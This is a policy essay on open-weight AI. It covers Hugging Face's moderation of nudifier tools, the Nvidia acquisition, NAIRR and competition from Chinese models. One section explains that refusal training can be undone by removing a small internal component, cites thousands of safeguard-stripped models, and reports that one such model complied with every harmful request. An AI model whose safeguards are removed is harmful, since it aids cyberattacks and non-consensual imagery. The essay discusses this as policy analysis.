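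On July 30, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites further comments Hugging Face had given WIRED. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning results across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. Hassan asked for answers by August 20 on what limits prevented this, how many Spaces could make such images and how many the company had removed.

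Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter what goes into and comes out of its systems. On August 5, in a follow-up to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce these images, and said it had found such Spaces on the site. This doesn't refute the company's claim about scanning every request, but the company may not need to do that if it tests each popular image editor from time to time and suspends those that fail.

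Spaces are also easier to moderate than downloads, because the application runs on the site and the host can switch it off. The study therefore found a failure of moderation, and only indirectly a harm from releasing weights. Removing a Space leaves copies of the model on other people's computers.

Copies of banned models tend to reappear online. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described how users saved models from the sharing site Civitai that imitated particular people, then uploaded them to Hugging Face after Civitai banned such models under pressure from payment companies. Asked about similar uploads for Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and it encouraged people to report it.

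Moderation by a few large sites could still make a difference. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI video comes disproportionately from a few models, and that people mostly get variants of those models from a few sites. Determined users can look elsewhere, but many of the people who typed a request into a free web page probably wouldn't.

In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" systems, the kind of use-specific rule Delangue asked for. It is due to take effect on December 2. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban covers systems designed to make intimate images without consent and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Stan argued that the ban would miss the tools on Hugging Face because they aren't apps, but the wording about safeguards could cover a general image editor that undresses people on request. A rule on uses can therefore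 also put duties on the people who build and host the tools. In France, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police service for reporting illegal content.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Once someone has downloaded a model, the only safeguards left are those in its weights. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is easy to undo. Researchers found in 2024 that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal workings, and people have since built tools to remove that part.

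Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The company's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In October it took down one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but it left similar ones up and didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why. By then Nvidia, a much larger firm, had announced that it was buying the company.

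A model that never refuses requests can be built for legitimate purposes. That July, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the log of the attack on its systems. But models that never refuse can also do real damage. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, after the researchers had removed its safeguards, the model complied with every harmful request.

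A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text. This is hard for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill, but may work better for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing material related to biological threats from the training text of small language models. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training, far more than refusal training usually withstands. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and an attacker with enough data and computing power could train for longer.

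Matheny's red teaming would therefore have to test the model both as shipped and after testers had removed its refusals and retrained it, as an attacker could. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Its staff trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models. It did slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI judged these results acceptable under a standard it had written itself, and published the weights.

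## Competition, concentration and the American lead

Delangue argued on economic grounds that openness spreads the gains from AI among small firms and keeps the largest ones in check, and that it keeps the United States ahead of other countries. The first claim could be true without the second, because a company in Shenzhen can download an open model as easily as one in Ohio.

### Small firms and small models

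His evidence for the first claim was mostly anecdotal. When Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked what smaller companies needed, Delangue told her about marble cutters who used AI to identify materials and a print shop that used it to generate pictures for T-shirts and phone covers. In the hearing record, he doesn't name these businesses or say how much they gained. The print shop could also have used Midjourney, which is closed.

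Hugging Face gave better reasons in March 2025, when three of its staff answered a White House request for input on an AI action plan. Hugging Face (2025) argued that a company that uses an open model avoids the cost of developing its own, can adapt the model to its work, and doesn't depend on a single supplier. The company can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas the provider of a closed service can change the model without asking. Farshchi had also mentioned privacy, since a customer who has the whole model doesn't have to send its data to anyone.

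The submission's numbers are weaker. It says that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value. Those figures match a 2024 Harvard Business School estimate for ordinary open-source software, not AI models. The larger figure in that estimate is what companies would have to spend if each had to write the software itself, not a return on investment. The submission also cites a survey in which 51% of companies using open-source AI tools reported a positive return, against 41% of the others, but the companies that chose those tools may have done better because they had better engineers.

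Delangue expected small models to handle most AI tasks. Lieu asked whether any large language model could make money, given reports that OpenAI had lost over $500 million the year before. Farshchi said he didn't know OpenAI's plans. Delangue replied that large language models were only a small part of AI, and that companies mostly used smaller, specialised models that cost less to run. He said a bank's customer chatbot doesn't need to explain the meaning of life. He didn't say whether large models would ever be profitable.

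He still held to this forecast in November 2025, when he said at an Axios event that there was an "LLM bubble" that might burst the following year. He again used the bank chatbot as his example. He was partly right, because many companies now run several models and customise them for particular jobs. But specialised models haven't replaced the large general ones. The most capable general models are closed, and they write software and carry out long tasks on their own.

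### The shortage of computing power

Farshchi was more worried about the cost of building models than about who could use them. In his written statement, he said that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere spent more than $100 million to train their largest language models, and that a small group of companies, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, supplied the computing power. In his speech, he added that Google and Microsoft were investing in startups on condition that the startups spent the money on their investors' computers. Such deals give the investor a stake in a possible rival and return much of its money as revenue.

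He compared this concentration to Standard Oil, which at its peak refined about 90% of American oil. No cloud company had a share that large in 2023, and the three he named competed with one another. The comparison works better as a description of dependence, because AI startups needed computers from companies building competing models, much as independent oil producers had needed Standard's pipelines.

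A firm that uses free weights avoids the cost of training a model but still has to pay to run it, and a large model needs a lot of memory. MosaicML's MPT-7B, which Farshchi praised at the hearing, has about 7 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters need 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80, so just storing the model takes nine of them. A small firm would probably rent the chips, quite possibly from Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

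Delangue's forecast matters here because openness helps small firms far more if small models are good enough. MosaicML reported training MPT-7B for about $200,000, which a startup could afford. The largest models were still too expensive for almost everyone to train.

Both men therefore backed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme to give researchers computing power, data and models. A federal task force had published a plan for it in January 2023, with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, enough for roughly four training runs at the price of GPT-4 if spent on nothing else. In his written statement, Delangue also asked for support for small businesses doing public-interest research, and wanted NAIRR to provide access to AI systems as well as hardware. Farshchi hoped it would help competitors of the three cloud companies and perhaps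 give computing power directly to startups.

Lofgren asked whether public investment could still make a difference, since Sam Altman had recently suggested that nobody might be able to catch up in computing power. Farshchi thought it could, because the big companies had built their machines for other purposes and the government could build some specifically for training language models. He also wanted Congress to give large grants to a few leading researchers, as the Defense Department did. He credited OpenAI's success to concentrated resources, and acknowledged in his written statement that concentrating resources was in tension with widening access.

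The National Science Foundation launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. By April 2025 it had made over 150 awards, in fields from cybersecurity to wildfire detection, MeriTalk reported. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to make NAIRR permanent, had failed in the previous Congress. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired part of the 2023 hearing, reintroduced it, according to NYU's *NAIRR ‘Essential’ to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*. Later in 2025 the foundation invited proposals for a centre to run NAIRR after the pilot. The programme has helped academics, but it is far too small to reduce the cloud companies' dominance of the market.

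### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

In July 2026, *Pourquoi l’IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer* (Begeek, 2026) reported that Delangue still saw a problem if four or five giants controlled AI. Less than two months later, Nvidia, whose chips train and run most of the world's large models, confirmed that it was buying his company, Hugging Face. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the price at about 86 times the company's revenue, which implies revenue of around $150 million.

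Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every kind of model, cloud and computing platform. Nvidia has reason to want open models to succeed, since everyone who runs one needs chips. Cirrone (2026), in *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, described the purchase as a bet on open-source AI at a time when Nvidia's major customers were becoming its competitors. Nvidia could still use the site to favour its own chips over its competitors', and Huang's promise doesn't bind his successors.

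MosaicML had also lost its independence. Four days after Farshchi described the startup to Congress as a challenger, Databricks, a much larger data company, announced that it was buying MosaicML for $1.3 billion. Open models lowered the cost of entry for both startups but didn't keep them independent.

### Openness and the American lead

Delangue based his second claim on three premises: that published research and open-source software had built America's lead, that growing secrecy was eroding it, and that secrecy slowed the United States more than China.

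Delangue had good evidence that openness had sped up the whole field. In his opening statement he listed the transformer paper, two other influential papers and several widely used software tools, and said that Americans had invented the tools. One of the papers, on latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, came mainly from researchers at German universities. He didn't mention that openness also lets Americans build on foreign work like this, which helps his case. But Google made the transformer paper available to everyone, including researchers in China, so publication alone can't explain why American companies benefited most from it. They also had more money, more chips and many of the best engineers.

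Delangue offered no evidence for the other two premises. He told Lieu that America's leadership had diminished as the field became less open, but the strongest language model at the time, GPT-4, was closed and American. Lucas had some evidence that China was catching up, a ranking in which nine of the ten universities publishing the most AI papers were Chinese. The ranking shows that China was publishing a lot, which fits Delangue's view of how countries get ahead, but it doesn't show that China was catching up because of American secrecy.

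Lieu said he generally supported open source, but he objected to relying on it for national leadership because rivals could copy the work and he couldn't see how companies would make money if they gave everything away. He described an immigrant in his district who was designing a much faster chip. Lieu thought that people like this came to America partly because its laws stopped others from copying their inventions.

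He also pointed out that patents already limit how open science is. Delangue answered that the most important AI research had been published anyway. Both were right about the transformer. Google patented it but also published the research, and OpenAI was still able to build ChatGPT on it. A patent makes an invention public while restricting its use, so it is more compatible with open science than either man suggested.

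Lieu then accepted open research but still objected to open products. Delangue's best examples were papers and software tools, which don't show that a company should also release its weights. Turning a paper's method into a good model still takes engineers, data and an expensive training run, whereas anyone who downloads released weights gets a model whose training the developer has already paid for. Open research therefore tends to favour the country with the most computing power, which in 2023 was the United States, while open weights help countries with less.

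### What Murdick expected from China

Murdick called China a "peer innovator", never far ahead or behind. But in his written statement, he said deploying large language models didn't seem to be a high priority there. He thought the Communist Party cared more about mass surveillance and military command, and feared models that might produce politically sensitive text. At the hearing, he gave the examples of a chatbot that brought up Tiananmen Square or compared China's president to Winnie the Pooh.

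He was right about the fear, but it did not stop Chinese companies from releasing language models, which they censored. A 2025 report by the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, summarised in HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, found that DeepSeek altered its answers to match the party's propaganda, as Chinese law requires.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and DeepSeek published a paper on how it trained the model. CyberScoop described a panic in US markets. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good models needed so many of its chips.

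In April the House Science Committee's research subcommittee held a hearing about DeepSeek. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, Lofgren said that the company had made Americans realise they couldn't take their leadership for granted. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market institute, urged Congress to embrace open-source AI and let it spread around the world. He argued that China would supply the world's models if Americans didn't. Brian Babin, by then the committee's chairman, asked whether DeepSeek's figures for R1 were accurate, and Thierer said that nobody could verify them from public information.

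The White House reached a similar conclusion in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It said that open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards, and that America needed leading ones. Developers would still decide whether to release their weights. The plan also called for a lasting NAIRR and for help for small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

This was close to what Hugging Face had asked for. Its March submission had recommended expanding NAIRR, reserving some publicly funded computing for open-source projects, and making more data available to small developers. Publishers were selling data to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, and Hugging Face feared that only rich firms could afford it. But the White House had received more than 10,000 responses, so the resemblance doesn't show that Hugging Face changed anyone's mind.

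### American companies on Chinese models

Sixteen months later, America still lacked the models the plan had called for. On November 20, 2026, Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China published a joint investigation. Their committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already common in American business, and that no American open-weight model could compete with them on both price and performance (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

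Airbnb was one of their main examples. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the company used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, would take six months. Neither company paid the developers to use the models.

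The chairmen compared this to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment from ZTE. They warned that removing the models later would also take years and cost billions, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They had a point that models are hard to trace, because a company can adapt and rename a model and put it inside another product, and its customers may never learn where it came from.

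The comparison is poor in other respects. An American company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the Chinese developer goes bankrupt or Beijing forbids exports, as it has reportedly considered doing for China's most advanced models. The company would lose only later versions. Running a model on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledged. That risk is much greater with DeepSeek's own website and app. Hidden flaws are harder to rule out, because a user can't find all of them by testing.

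### Copying and the size of the gap

Some of this record supports Delangue. In December 2024 he predicted that China would start to lead the AI race because it led in open source. In August 2026 he told CNBC that China was "clearly dominating" open models (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, more than any other country's. Delangue said that Chinese developers built on one another's published work while the big American ones worked "in silos", which gave a reason for his earlier claim that secrecy slows America more than China.

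The download figure measures popularity among open models on one website. It doesn't count use of ChatGPT or Claude, and automated systems may download the same model many times. Although the figure is strong evidence that China leads in open-weight models, it is weak evidence of a lead in AI overall.

Lieu's worry about copying also looks reasonable. DeepSeek's first large language model, released in 2023, largely followed the design of Meta's LLaMA. But closed models can be copied too. In distillation, a developer sends a closed model tens of thousands of questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reported in April 2026 that the White House had accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, and the chairmen attributed much of China's apparent progress to it. If they are right, sharing among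 Chinese developers explains less of their progress than Delangue suggested, and keeping models closed protects American developers less than Lieu hoped.

His question about revenue has been harder to answer. Airbnb and DoorDash got useful models for free, which benefits them but not Alibaba. The chairmen wrote that leading Chinese developers were losing a lot of money and relied on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing to stay in business. Some had begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An American company without such support has less reason to give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, unless, like Nvidia, it makes its money from something else.

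Estimates of America's remaining lead vary. The select committee's 2025 report on DeepSeek put it at about three months, not the often-cited 18. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the same committee, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Garbarino and Moolenaar argued that even six months was no longer a safe assumption in areas such as hacking. They cited an open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM. In September 2026, an American developer found it about as good at building cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The example therefore suggests a gap of about five months, only a month shorter than the six they questioned.

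Delangue told CNBC that he wouldn't be surprised if China began to dominate among the most capable models of any kind by the end of 2026 or in 2027. In early December China led in open-weight models, but the strongest models available to the public were still closed and American. Their developers also had better unreleased models, so a comparison of public models probably understates the American lead.
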